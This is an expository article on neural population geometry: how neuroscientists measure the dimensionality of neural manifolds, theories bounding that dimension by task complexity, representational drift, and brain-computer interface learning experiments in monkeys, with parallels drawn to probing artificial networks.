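# Task dependence and representational drift in neural population geometry, and lessons for AI

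## What neural manifolds and representational drift are

A neural manifold is the flat or curved surface that the joint activity of many neurons occupies while an animal perceives, moves or rests. Representational drift is a gradual change in the neural activity that accompanies a given stimulus, place or action, while behaviour stays stable. Both terms come from systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons produce perception and behaviour. The terms spread once laboratories could record hundreds of neurons at once and find the same neurons again weeks later.

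The idea of neural manifolds grew out of the surprising finding that a small number of shared patterns accounted for most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Perich (2026) recounts in *Dimensionality* that, from the early 2000s, recordings from the locust's olfactory system and from the premotor and prefrontal cortex of primates gave much the same result. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) describe similar manifolds in both biological and artificial networks, which arise when the activity of neurons varies with the stimulus or through the network's internal dynamics.

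### From a table of firing rates to a path

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so a recording is first a list of spike times for each neuron. Experimenters turn these lists into firing rates by counting spikes in short time bins and smoothing the counts. *Local field potentials reflect cortical population dynamics*, a study of motor and sensory cortical areas, used 30-millisecond bins and a bell-shaped smoothing window with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The resulting table of firing rates has one row per neuron and one column per time bin.

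Imagine three neurons in an animal that turns once on the spot, with rates in spikes per second:

| | Facing north | Facing east | Facing south | Facing west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Neuron B | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each column is the population activity at one moment. The state space has one axis per neuron, so the first column becomes the point (15, 10, 10), the next becomes (10, 15, 10), and the moments between them give the points in between. If the rates of A and B follow a cosine and a sine of the heading, the point moves once around a circle of radius 5 during one full turn. The circle lies flat because neuron C's rate never changes. Neurons are noisy, so a real recording would give a fuzzy band around the circle.

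Suppose next that neuron C fires at 12 spikes per second when the animal faces north or south and at 8 when it faces east or west. The ring now rises at two opposite points and dips at the two between them, like the rim of a saddle, so it no longer lies in a single plane.

### Three kinds of dimension

In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish three quantities that researchers often call "dimension". Ambient dimension is the number of axes in the state space, which equals the number of recorded neurons. It is three for both rings and does not depend on how the activity is organised. Embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity, which is two for the flat ring and three for the bent one. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify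 the activity's position on the manifold. It is one for both rings, since the heading alone determines that position.

Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects which information the neurons carry, and embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes it. The rings illustrate why bending might matter to a brain. Suppose a downstream neuron must respond when the animal faces north or south and stay quiet when it faces east or west, but can only compare a fixed weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. It cannot do this with the flat ring, because no straight cut separates one pair of opposite points from the other. With the bent ring, a threshold of 10 on neuron C is enough. However, Jazayeri and Ostojic note that spreading information over arbitrarily many embedding dimensions can harm generalisation to new situations.

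Researchers usually find embedding dimensions with principal component analysis. It first subtracts each neuron's average rate, which centres the cloud of points at the origin. It then finds the straight line along which the points spread out most, then the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on until there are as many lines, called principal components, as neurons. The variance along each one is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvalues are 12.5, 12.5 and 0 for the flat ring, and 12.5, 12.5 and 2 for the bent ring.

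Researchers then have to decide how many components to keep, and the rule they use can change how many dimensions they report. Two components capture about 93% of the bent ring's variance, so a threshold of 80% gives two dimensions and a threshold of 95% gives three. *Local field potentials reflect cortical population dynamics* fixed the numbers in advance, based on earlier work, at ten components for primary motor cortex, fifteen for dorsal premotor cortex, and eight for area 2, a sensory region.

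Principal component analysis fits flat spaces, so no cutoff will make it return a dimension of one for a ring. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, points out that it finds an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. Estimating the intrinsic dimension itself requires a method that can follow a curve. One family of methods counts each point's neighbours within a small radius and measures how the count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a ring and quadruples it on a sheet. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, warn that common methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so they tend to underestimate high dimensions. Linear methods overestimate the dimension of curved surfaces. The choice of estimator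 may explain some of the conflicting reports of low-dimensional and high-dimensional activity.

### The participation ratio

Many studies avoid the cutoff by computing the participation ratio, a measure of embedding dimension that uses every eigenvalue λ:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If four eigenvalues are all 5, their sum is 20 and the sum of their squares is 100, so the participation ratio is 20²/100 = 4. If they are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is still 20, but the squares add up to 292 and the ratio drops to about 1.4. Counting non-zero eigenvalues would give four dimensions in both cases, but the participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which the activity hardly varies. The ratio is exactly 2 for the flat ring and 2.3 for the bent ring.

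Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, attribute the participation ratio's popularity to this softness. One tiny extra eigenvalue raises a plain count by one but barely changes the participation ratio. They also show that the ordinary estimate is too low when data are limited. Under simplifying assumptions, its reciprocal is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the number of stimuli, the number of neurons and the true dimension. An experiment with 100 stimuli and 100 neurons would then give an estimate of about 25 when the true dimension is 50. Comparing raw values between two laboratories, or between a brain and a language model, is therefore risky unless the samples match or the estimates are corrected for this bias.

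### Circuit or task

Neuroscientists disagree about why estimates of neural dimensionality are low. Some think the circuit's wiring permits only certain patterns of activity across neurons. Others think the animals were simply doing tasks that require few patterns, whatever the wiring would allow.

Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, define a neural manifold as "the possible collective states of a population of neurons given the constraints". Those constraints may be intrinsic to the circuit, such as its connectivity, or extrinsic, such as the behaviour. The definition covers possible states, but a recording contains only those the animal happened to visit. In an earlier essay, The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, Perich added that the activity must lie on a smooth, continuous surface whose intrinsic dimension is smaller than the number of neurons.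 Applying dimensionality reduction to a table of firing rates does not establish that any of these conditions hold.

The task can limit the dimension an experimenter measures. If an animal only ever turns on the spot, its recorded neural activity will form a ring, even if the same neurons could fill a much larger region during a hunt. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, formalized this idea as neural task complexity, an upper bound on dimension computed from the range of the task variables and how smoothly activity varies with them. They think a low bound probably explains the low dimension found in a wide variety of experiments. If so, experimenters will need a richer task to measure a higher dimension, because recording more neurons during the same task will not raise it.

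Evidence that the circuit limits dimensionality comes from animals with no task. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from the visual cortex of mice that stood or ran on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen, with 125 to 520 neurons per session. They extrapolated to larger populations and estimated that the participation ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons. Correlations between neurons explain how it can level off. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) showed that, in the simplest case, where all neurons are equally variable and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the participation ratio can never exceed 1/ρ². A correlation of 0.1 therefore caps it at 100, however many neurons there are. In the mouse data,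 the average correlation mattered less than the spread of correlations around it. Using a network model, Dahmen and colleagues trace that spread to strong recurrent connections, through which neurons in the same circuit excite and inhibit each other.

These findings are compatible. A circuit can cap the dimension of neural activity while a simple task keeps it well below that cap, and the mice shown a blank screen were still free to run, so behaviour had not been removed. Researchers still dispute whether wiring or the task sets the limit in a given experiment. A limit set by wiring should persist when the task changes and make some new patterns hard to learn, whereas a limit set by the task should lift as soon as the animal does something more varied.

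Humphries distinguishes two views of low-dimensional descriptions of neural activity. On what he calls the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient tool for making sense of large neural recordings. On the strong principle, the circuit computes with the few shared signals, and each neuron is a noisy contributor to them. Low dimensionality measured in one simple task is consistent with both principles.

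Part of the disagreement about neural manifolds is over terminology, which Perich addresses in an essay of September 2026. He compares a manifold to a printed sheet folded into an origami crane. The sheet is two-dimensional for someone reading the text, but the crane is three-dimensional for someone looking for its wings. For grid cells, which are neurons that track an animal's position, he counts at least three valid dimensionalities in a single task: two for the surface of a torus, about six for its embedding, and more than a hundred for the neurons. Two groups can therefore report high and low dimensionality from the same recording without contradicting each other. The essay does not settle whether the same surface would appear in a different task, which only an experiment can show.

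### What it means for a code to drift

Recordings have shown that the neural activity behind a familiar perception or a practised skill changes over days and weeks, although neuroscientists long assumed it would stay roughly fixed. One of the early studies recorded from the parietal cortex of mice running a familiar maze. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) lists the hippocampus and the parietal, visual, auditory and piriform (olfactory) cortex among the areas where researchers have since reported drift.

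A decoder is a rule that computes a variable from population activity. In the flat ring example, a decoder could compute the heading from neurons A and B and ignore C. If C develops its gentle rise and fall some weeks later, the activity measurably changes and the ring bends. The decoder's output stays the same because the change lies in its null space, the directions in which activity can change without changing a given readout. If instead A settles at a constant 10 and C takes over A's old pattern, the ring is flat and as large as before, but it lies in a different plane. The old decoder can then report only east or west, because B is the only one of its inputs that still varies with heading.

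The animals in these studies perform as well as before, although an animal that relied on the old decoder would become disoriented. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* examines the proposal that enough of the change falls in the null space to preserve performance, which is easier when a few signals are spread redundantly over many neurons. Another proposal is that the readout changes along with the code. Both may be partly true.

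Researchers also disagree about whether drift is useful. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a review of memory research, reports three views: that drift is an inconvenience the brain must compensate for, that it helps an animal keep learning, and that it marks memories with the time they formed. The cause of drift is also unsettled. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* sets out the main candidates, which include ongoing changes in synapses, changes in how readily neurons fire, and small changes in the animal's behaviour that experimenters did not account for. If these changes in behaviour explained all of the apparent drift, there would be no drift in the strict sense, because the definition requires that behaviour stay the same.

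### The same terms for artificial networks

An artificial neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers, using weights set by training. Units take the place of neurons, and activations take the place of firing rates. Researchers vary the inputs, such as images or passages of text, where a neuroscientist would vary the stimulus or the task. The table has one row per unit and one column per input, and everything said above about rings and eigenvalues applies to it. One practical difference is that a researcher with access to the model can record every unit, but nobody can present every possible text, so the choice of inputs still limits what the table can show.

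A probe is the counterpart of the neuroscientist's decoder. It is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from a network's activations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, uses logistic regression as its standard example. A researcher has to name the variable before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder removes this requirement. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then work out what each direction, or feature, stands for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, cautions that finding information in a network's activations does not settle what one may conclude from its presence.

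A language model contains a curve similar to the bent ring. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already holds. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve with intrinsic dimension one, and six principal components capture 95% of its variance. Although the curve is not straight, a linear probe read the count from an early layer almost perfectly (R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Ten features from a learned dictionary tile the curve, each responding to a range of counts such as 35 to 55. When the researchers replaced the activity within those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line, so the model uses the curve to place line breaks.

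Applying the idea of drift to artificial networks takes more care, because a network's weights stay fixed once training stops, so the same input keeps producing the same activations. Researchers can see change over time only by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. Si and Qin passed one fixed set of images through every checkpoint of networks that were learning a series of tasks. When training also included examples from earlier tasks, accuracy on the first task stayed high while the activations for its images kept changing.

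## Theory of how many dimensions a task allows

Gao and Ganguli proposed neural task complexity in 2015 to quantify the complaint that laboratory tasks are too simple, giving experimenters a number to compare with the dimension of their recordings. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) proved that this number is an upper bound on dimension and tested it on recordings from two monkeys. They also surveyed 20 published experiments on memory, decisions, sensory detection and movement in macaques, rodents and insects, and found low-dimensional activity in almost all of them. Their theory applies to activity averaged over many repetitions of a task, a very common design in such experiments.

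### A path with a limited rate of turning

When a monkey reaches for a single target, its average neural activity traces a path through state space that lasts for a time T. The pattern of activity across neurons takes a time τ, the correlation time, to change appreciably. The path is therefore nearly straight over intervals much shorter than τ. It can bend into a new dimension about once every τ, so the number of dimensions it can enter is proportional to T/τ.

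To find the constant of proportionality, Gao and colleagues rewrote the participation ratio. It usually starts from the covariances between neurons. They started instead from a table C, whose entry C_ab measures how similar the whole population's activity is at moments a and b. The two tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a common scale, so they give the same participation ratio, which now needs no eigenvalues at all:

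$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_a C_{aa}\right)^2}{\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2}$$

The numerator depends only on how large the activity is at each moment. The denominator includes the similarity of the activity at every pair of different moments, so making the activity less alike across moments raises the dimension.

The proof removes structure from the data in steps, none of which can lower the dimension. One step replaces all the similarities at the same time lag with their average. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the fraction's denominator cannot grow. Another step sets the similarities at long lags to zero, which erases any return to an earlier pattern. These steps leave only a curve of how similarity fades with lag.

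When T is much longer than τ, the dimension of these simplified data is T/τ times a constant that depends on the curve's shape. In the monkeys, the curve was close to the Gaussian exp(−(lag/τ)²). For this curve, τ is the lag at which similarity has dropped to about 37% of its maximum, and the constant is √(2/π), or about 0.8. Neural activity during a 600-millisecond reach with a τ of 126 milliseconds can therefore span at most about 3.8 dimensions.

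### Adding the direction of the reach

The monkeys reached in eight directions, so two variables, the time into the reach and the angle of the target, describe each moment of the task. Together they form a cylinder, with time along its length and angle around its circumference. The corresponding population activity forms a curved sheet in state space. The sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two, but it can bend through many more embedding dimensions.

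Activity also changes gradually with angle. Let Δ be the angular counterpart of τ. It is roughly the width of an average neuron's tuning curve, the graph of its firing rate against reach direction. A full circle spans 2π radians, so at any one moment the activity can visit at most √(2/π) × 2π/Δ dimensions as the direction varies. The sheet has the most room when its bending over time is independent of its bending over angle, and the two limits then multiply:

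$$NTC = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}$$

The same reasoning works for any number K of task variables. If variable k covers a range L_k, and activity changes appreciably over a distance λ_k, then

$$NTC = C\,\frac{\prod_{k=1}^{K} L_k}{\prod_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k}, \qquad D \le \min(M, NTC)$$

where D is the participation ratio, M is the number of recorded neurons, and C is (2/π)^(K/2) if similarity fades along a Gaussian curve for every variable. For a finite set of P unrelated stimuli the bound is simply P.

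### Two monkeys and three explanations

The recordings came from the motor and premotor cortex.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons (M) | 109 | 42 |
| Duration of a reach (T) | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correlation time (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation angle (Δ) | 1.82 rad | 1.91 rad |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimension (D) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Measured dimension as a share of the bound | 68% | 53% |

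For monkey H, the bound is 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or 10.5. A dimension of 7.1 looks tiny beside 109 neurons but fairly large beside 10.5. Gao and colleagues use this comparison to sort experiments into three regimes:

| Measured dimension | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the number of neurons, far below the NTC | The sample of neurons is too small | Record more neurons |
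| Close to the NTC, far below the number of neurons | The task is simple and the activity is smooth | Use a richer task |
| Far below both | Something else restricts the activity | Look for a constraint in the circuit |

A measured dimension suggests a circuit constraint beyond the task's simplicity and the activity's smoothness only if it is far below both the number of recorded neurons and the NTC. If it is close to the number of neurons, recording more of them might reveal a higher dimension. If it is close to the NTC, the activity already spans almost as many dimensions as simplicity and smoothness allow, so no further constraint is needed to explain it.

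Gao and colleagues concluded that the activity in both monkeys had a low dimension because the task was simple and the activity was smooth. The dimension hardly changed when they discarded one third or two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's. When they analysed 100 to 600 millisecond stretches of the reach, the dimension grew roughly in proportion to T/τ.

They predict that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in macaque motor cortex during this task would not raise the dimension above 10.5 in monkey H or 8.6 in monkey G. They assume that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. If neurons elsewhere in the region, or of another cell type, had much sharper tuning, Δ would shrink and the bound would rise.

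### Why a hundred neurons can be enough

A recording might have the right number of dimensions and still distort the shape of the path, a serious concern when it samples only a hundred neurons out of millions. Gao and colleagues addressed this with the mathematics of random projections, which describes how much of an object's shape survives projection onto a lower-dimensional space chosen at random.

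If an experimenter records only two of three neurons, a path in the three-neuron state space appears as its projection onto the plane of those two neurons. When the path runs diagonally, so that all three neurons take part, each of the three possible projections looks much like the original. But if the path runs almost entirely along the axis of the unrecorded neuron, the projection captures almost none of it.

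Mathematicians had already worked out how many random projections preserve the distances between points on a smooth surface. Gao and colleagues translated their result into a number of neurons:

$$M = \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\left(c_1 \log NTC + c_2 \log N + c_3\right)$$

Here ε is the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points, K is the number of task variables, N is the number of neurons in the region, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a region with a thousand times as many neurons requires a sample that is larger only by a fixed amount. The sample size depends much more strongly on precision, and halving the error quadruples it.

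The argument assumes that the manifold is randomly oriented relative to the neurons' axes. This is plausible where most neurons respond to a mixture of task variables, as many do in prefrontal and motor cortex. It is less plausible for sparse codes, in which only a few neurons are active at a time. In simulations of sparse activity, the logarithmic relation still held, but more neurons were needed.

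To check the assumption in the monkeys, Gao and colleagues treated the recorded neurons as the whole population. They drew 200 smaller samples from these neurons for each sample size and duration, and measured the distortion. The number of neurons needed for a given error rose linearly with the logarithm of the duration, as the formula predicts (R² between 0.83 and 0.98). Random samples of neurons also did about as well as true random projections. However, the test compares small samples with 109 or 42 neurons, so it cannot show how well those neurons represent the millions around them.

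The theory can also help in planning an experiment. For a monkey reaching to any point on a sphere around its shoulder, Gao and colleagues estimated an NTC of about 25, and that an experiment would need to record at least 300 neurons for an error of 20%. They let both angles that define a reach range over a full circle, which covers the sphere twice. Counting each point once would roughly halve the NTC, to about 13.

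### Objections to the bound

Gao and colleagues point out that the theorem sets only an upper bound, so the measured dimension need not match it, even though τ and Δ come from the same recording. To show this, they simulated a network of 400 neurons whose dimension stays well below the bound. The network contains a hidden chain of activity patterns, each of which feeds the next. Random input moves quickly down the chain, so the activity changes quickly. τ was 7.8 time steps in a run of 800, which gives a bound of 102. But each link amplifies the signal, so the patterns near the end of the chain account for most of the variance, and the participation ratio was only 40. By contrast, simulated activity that was random apart from its smoothness had a participation ratio of 26, equal to its bound.

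This answers the charge of circularity, but it also shows that the regimes are not sharply separated. The simulated network reached 39% of its bound, which Gao and colleagues treat as a sign of a circuit constraint, while monkey G reached 53%, which they treat as a sign that there is none. They give no cutoff between the two. They also note that the formula slightly underestimates the bound when T is only a few times τ, as it was in both monkeys, so the true bounds may be somewhat higher. The data from monkey G are therefore compatible with a modest circuit constraint.

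A deeper difficulty is that the numerator of the NTC describes the task, but the denominator describes the neurons. Suppose that recurrent connections in monkey H's motor cortex broaden the tuning curves. Without them, Δ would be half as large and the bound would be 21 instead of 10.5. The wiring would have halved the number of available dimensions, yet the recorded dimension would still be close to its bound, and the circuit would seem unnecessary to explain it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity is as high-dimensional as possible "given basic task constraints and neural smoothness constraints", which is a weaker claim than that the task alone keeps the dimension low. Separating the effects of these two constraints would require a different task and a check on whether τ and Δ stayed the same, but they had only shorter or narrower pieces of one task.

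The bound can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a monkey repeats the same one-second movement for a minute, and τ is 126 milliseconds, the bound for the whole minute is about 380, but activity that retraces the same loop each time can span only about six dimensions. The measured dimension would be far below the bound because the task is repetitive, even if the wiring is ordinary. Measuring time from the start of each cycle avoids this mistake.

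Finally, the bound applies only to activity averaged across reaches. Monkey H made about 146 reaches in each direction and monkey G about 220, and averaging removes whatever differed from one reach to the next, including changes in attention and other internal states. Because these changes may add dimensions, activity on single trials could have many more dimensions than the bound allows for the average.

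### Intrinsic dimension in trained networks

The NTC is a limit on embedding dimension. Fadanni and colleagues instead studied intrinsic dimension in recurrent networks, which are artificial networks whose units feed back onto one another. They trained ten networks on each of 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, then recorded the activity of each network's 256 recurrent units over 200 trials. In some tasks, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction. In others, it had to pick the stronger of two stimuli or judge whether two stimuli matched.

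Their estimator works on small neighbourhoods of points, where even a curved surface is nearly flat. It estimates the dimension of each neighbourhood, discards neighbourhoods that are too curved or fit the model poorly, and takes the most common of the remaining estimates. On a sheet of intrinsic dimension two, rolled like a Swiss roll, it gave 2.04, while the same method applied to the whole sheet gave 2.73.

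In a network that had to respond to a stimulus immediately, the manifold was a cone. Activity started at the tip, where the network was silent, and spread out to a ring of end states, one for each response direction. Two coordinates, time along the cone and response direction around it, should nearly suffice to describe the activity, and the estimated dimension was 2.35. The cone also bent into several other dimensions of the activity space, so a linear method gave a dimension of seven.

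Intrinsic dimensions were similarly low in the other tasks. They were 2.2 to 2.6 for networks that responded to a single stimulus and close to 2.5 for most networks that matched stimuli. For networks that chose between two stimuli, they were usually 2 to 3 when the stimuli appeared together and 3.5 to 4 when a delay separated them. Fadanni and colleagues attribute the increase to memory, because a network that must hold the first stimulus until the second arrives can take many slightly different paths to the same end state.

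These values were fairly consistent across the ten trainings of each task, but the linear estimates were not. For the choice tasks, the linear count ranged from 4 to 15, and the participation ratio from 2 to 5. Every network had the same architecture, so the task and architecture together did not determine the embedding dimension, which also depended partly on how each training run bent the manifold. Intrinsic dimension followed the task's variables much more closely.

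Fadanni and colleagues also computed the NTC for these networks and found that it was generally much larger than the intrinsic dimension. In some tasks the participation ratio was close to 1, below the intrinsic dimension, because a single component that tracked time within the trial accounted for most of the variance. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, by Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, presents a solvable model of the opposite case, in which a few underlying variables generate activity that spreads over many dimensions.

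Fadanni and colleagues placed no restriction on the connections between units, so their trained networks support the view that simple tasks are enough to produce low intrinsic dimension. But training on a simple task may itself create connections that limit the dimension, and measuring a trained network on the task it learned cannot rule that out.

### What a manifold reveals about its circuit

Experimenters could not infer a circuit's wiring from a manifold, even if they were sure that the wiring had shaped it. Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, built recurrent networks of spiking model neurons and showed that circuits with different topologies can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics.

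The flat ring that population activity traces as an animal turns on the spot illustrates how this can happen. Each neuron's rate, relative to its average, is a·cos(heading) + b·sin(heading), where each neuron has its own a and b. In one circuit, all the neurons might be tuned equally strongly and differ only in their preferred heading. Their pairs (a, b) then lie on a circle, and one could arrange the neurons in a ring. In another circuit, a and b might be independent random numbers, so the neurons also differ in how strongly they respond, and their pairs fill a two-dimensional cloud. With enough neurons, the population activity moves round a near-perfect ring in both circuits.

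In an earlier conference abstract with the same title, Pezon (2024) calls the space of such single-neuron properties the functional similarity space. Its dimension can differ from the manifold's. In the example, it is one for the circle and two for the cloud, while the manifold's intrinsic dimension is one in both cases. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary on the 2026 paper, states that the models can generate low-dimensional dynamics with selectivity anywhere from ordered to fully random.

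Pezon and colleagues found, however, that circuit structure constrains both the dynamics on the manifold and the distribution of properties across single neurons, which gives researchers simple criteria for comparing a model with a recording. A participation ratio or a plot of the manifold leaves out that distribution. The 2024 abstract also describes a way to recover circuit structure from similarities between the activity of individual neurons. The method does not refer to the task, so it can detect structure that the task does not use. Pezon applied it to artificial data from different networks that performed the same simple task and whose true circuits were known.

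## Learning experiments with brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or machine, using a rule the experimenter sets. Experimenters can use it to directly test whether there are limits on which activity patterns a circuit can produce. In an ordinary recording, a pattern may be missing because the circuit cannot produce it or because the animal never needed it. With an interface, the experimenter can make the cursor respond to the missing pattern, reward the animal for moving the cursor, and see whether the pattern appears.

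The interface also lets experimenters know which activity causes the behaviour. Galgali and Mante point out in *Set in one’s thoughts* that experimenters who study learning in primates usually record only a small share of the neurons that may be changing, and often struggle to prove that a change in activity altered the movement. With an interface, only the recorded neurons drive the cursor directly, and the decoder specifies how every possible pattern of their activity will move it.

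### From calibration to a ten-dimensional manifold

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues recorded from the primary motor cortex of two macaques, J and L, in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). They treated the spikes on each electrode as one unit and used 85 to 91 units a day. The monkeys earned juice by moving a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it, while their hands stayed almost still.

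Each day began with about 80 calibration trials. On some days monkey J used the previous day's decoder, and on others it watched the cursor move by itself. Monkey L took over control of the cursor gradually. From these trials, Sadtler and colleagues estimated the manifold with factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that separates the variation units share from the variation private to each unit:

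$$u = \Lambda z + \mu + \varepsilon$$

Here u lists each unit's spike count in a 45-millisecond bin, z holds ten shared factors, Λ specifies how strongly each factor affects each unit, μ is the average activity and ε is the variation each unit doesn't share with the others. The manifold is the flat subspace spanned by the ten columns of Λ. The paper calls the number of factors the "intrinsic dimensionality", although it is an embedding dimension. The best-fitting number averaged 9.8 over 88 days and ranged from 4 to 16, but the experimenters used ten every day for consistency.

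The decoder first converted the units' activity into the ten factors, then converted the factors into a cursor velocity. With this "intuitive" decoder, the monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second.

### Two ways to scramble the decoder

Partway through each session, Sadtler and colleagues scrambled one of the two steps. A within-manifold perturbation shuffles the factors before the second step, and an outside-manifold perturbation shuffles the units before the first. The contribution of the current activity to the cursor's velocity changes as follows:

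$$\text{intuitive: } K S \beta\, u \qquad \text{within: } K P S \beta\, u \qquad \text{outside: } K S \beta P'\, u$$

The matrix β turns spike counts into factors, S rescales the factors, and K turns them into velocity. P reorders the ten factors and P′ reorders the units.

Where the experimenter applies the shuffle determines whether the animal needs new activity patterns to control the cursor. Suppose the cursor is controlled by the three neurons whose activity traces a flat ring as an animal turns on the spot. It moves up when neuron A fires above its average rate and right when neuron B does, while neuron C always fires at the same rate. If the experimenter swaps the ring's two dimensions, so that A controls rightward movement and B upward movement, the animal can move the cursor right with the activity it used to produce for up, and every pattern it needs is already on the ring. If the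 experimenter swaps neurons B and C instead, the animal can move the cursor sideways only by varying C's firing rate, which takes activity off the ring.

The two types of perturbation had to be equally difficult in other respects. Sadtler and colleagues searched millions of shuffles for ones that were neither trivial nor impossibly hard to learn. They checked that the two types did not differ significantly in how much they initially hurt performance, in the angle between the old and new decoders, or in how far individual units would have to shift their preferred directions of movement. Monkey J still had more dimensions to search with the outside-manifold decoders, because those decoders shuffled 39 units on average. For monkey L, they removed this difference by shuffling units in ten groups.

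Each session's score came from the monkey's best block of 50 trials, where 0 means no improvement after the switch and 1 means a full return to earlier performance.

| | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with the new decoder | 600 | 400 |
| Within-manifold sessions | 28 | 14 |
| Outside-manifold sessions | 39 | 15 |
| Difference in overall learning | P < 10⁻⁶ | P < 10⁻³ |
| Difference in success rate alone | P < 10⁻³ | P = 0.088 |
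| Difference in time to target alone | P < 10⁻⁴ | P = 0.0014 |

Both monkeys learned within-manifold perturbations far better than outside-manifold ones. *Learning by neural reassociation* (Golub, Sadtler and colleagues, 2018) describes one within-manifold session in which monkey J's success rate rose from 18% just after the decoder switch to 100%. The monkey's average time to target fell from 3.7 to 1.9 seconds, still about twice the 0.9 seconds it had needed with the intuitive decoder. In most outside-manifold sessions, performance stayed poor.

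After within-manifold sessions, monkey J briefly performed worse when the intuitive decoder returned, a usual sign of learning. This after-effect was much smaller after outside-manifold sessions. Monkey L's results showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant. Neither monkey got better at learning new decoders over the weeks of the study.

A few outside-manifold decoders were easy to learn. Sadtler and colleagues suspect that the calibration task was too simple to reveal all the patterns the circuit could readily produce, and that some decoders they classed as outside the manifold were therefore inside it. Such errors would have reduced the measured difference in learning between the two kinds of decoder. The result therefore does not depend on the manifold having exactly ten dimensions, and the researchers make no claim about the "true" dimensionality of motor cortex.

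Motivation is harder to rule out. The analysis excluded sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. For monkey J, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions but 2 of 30 within-manifold ones, so the animal may have given up more readily when the cursor was hard to control.

### Old patterns for new targets

A monkey facing a within-manifold perturbation has several ways to recover. Golub and colleagues compared three of them:

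- **Realignment:** the monkey produces new patterns that drive the cursor as fast and as accurately as possible through the new decoder.
- **Rescaling:** it increases variation along dimensions that now have less influence on the cursor and reduces it along those that have more.
- **Reassociation:** it keeps its existing patterns and uses them for different movements.

They calculated the activity each strategy would produce, given realistic firing rates and noise, and compared these predictions with data from 48 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys. Reassociation fitted the data best. After learning, the monkeys' activity patterns were about as close to the earlier patterns as the earlier patterns were to one another. The cursor moved in more accurate directions but hardly any faster, whereas realignment would have made it much faster.

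The repertoire changed somewhat. In 33 of the 48 sessions, the original ten dimensions kept at least 90% of their earlier share of the variance, but in the other 15, more of the activity had moved outside them. Sessions with greater improvement also tended to show slightly more variation along the dimensions the new decoder used, which is a weak sign of realignment (P = 0.05, 0.25 and 0.02 in the three monkeys).

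This is a tighter limit than the original experiment suggested. Galgali and Mante note that the monkeys could have improved by producing stronger versions of patterns they already had, but did not. Golub and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys might have done so if they had tried harder. Galgali and Mante think this is unlikely, because the monkeys chose the most accurate of the many possible ways to reuse their patterns.

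Internal states also affect learning. Hennig and colleagues (2021) found large, abrupt changes in motor cortical activity that resembled changes in arousal. These changes occurred whether they helped or hurt performance, and they predicted how quickly monkeys learned to reach different targets. Slow learning for one target may therefore partly reflect the animal's internal state.

Even when the neural repertoire looks the same, learning can have changed it. *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig et al., 2024) showed that after monkeys learned a new decoder, they used different activity with the familiar one. The altered activity still suited the new decoder and did not harm performance with the familiar decoder. Such a change can lie in the familiar decoder's null space.

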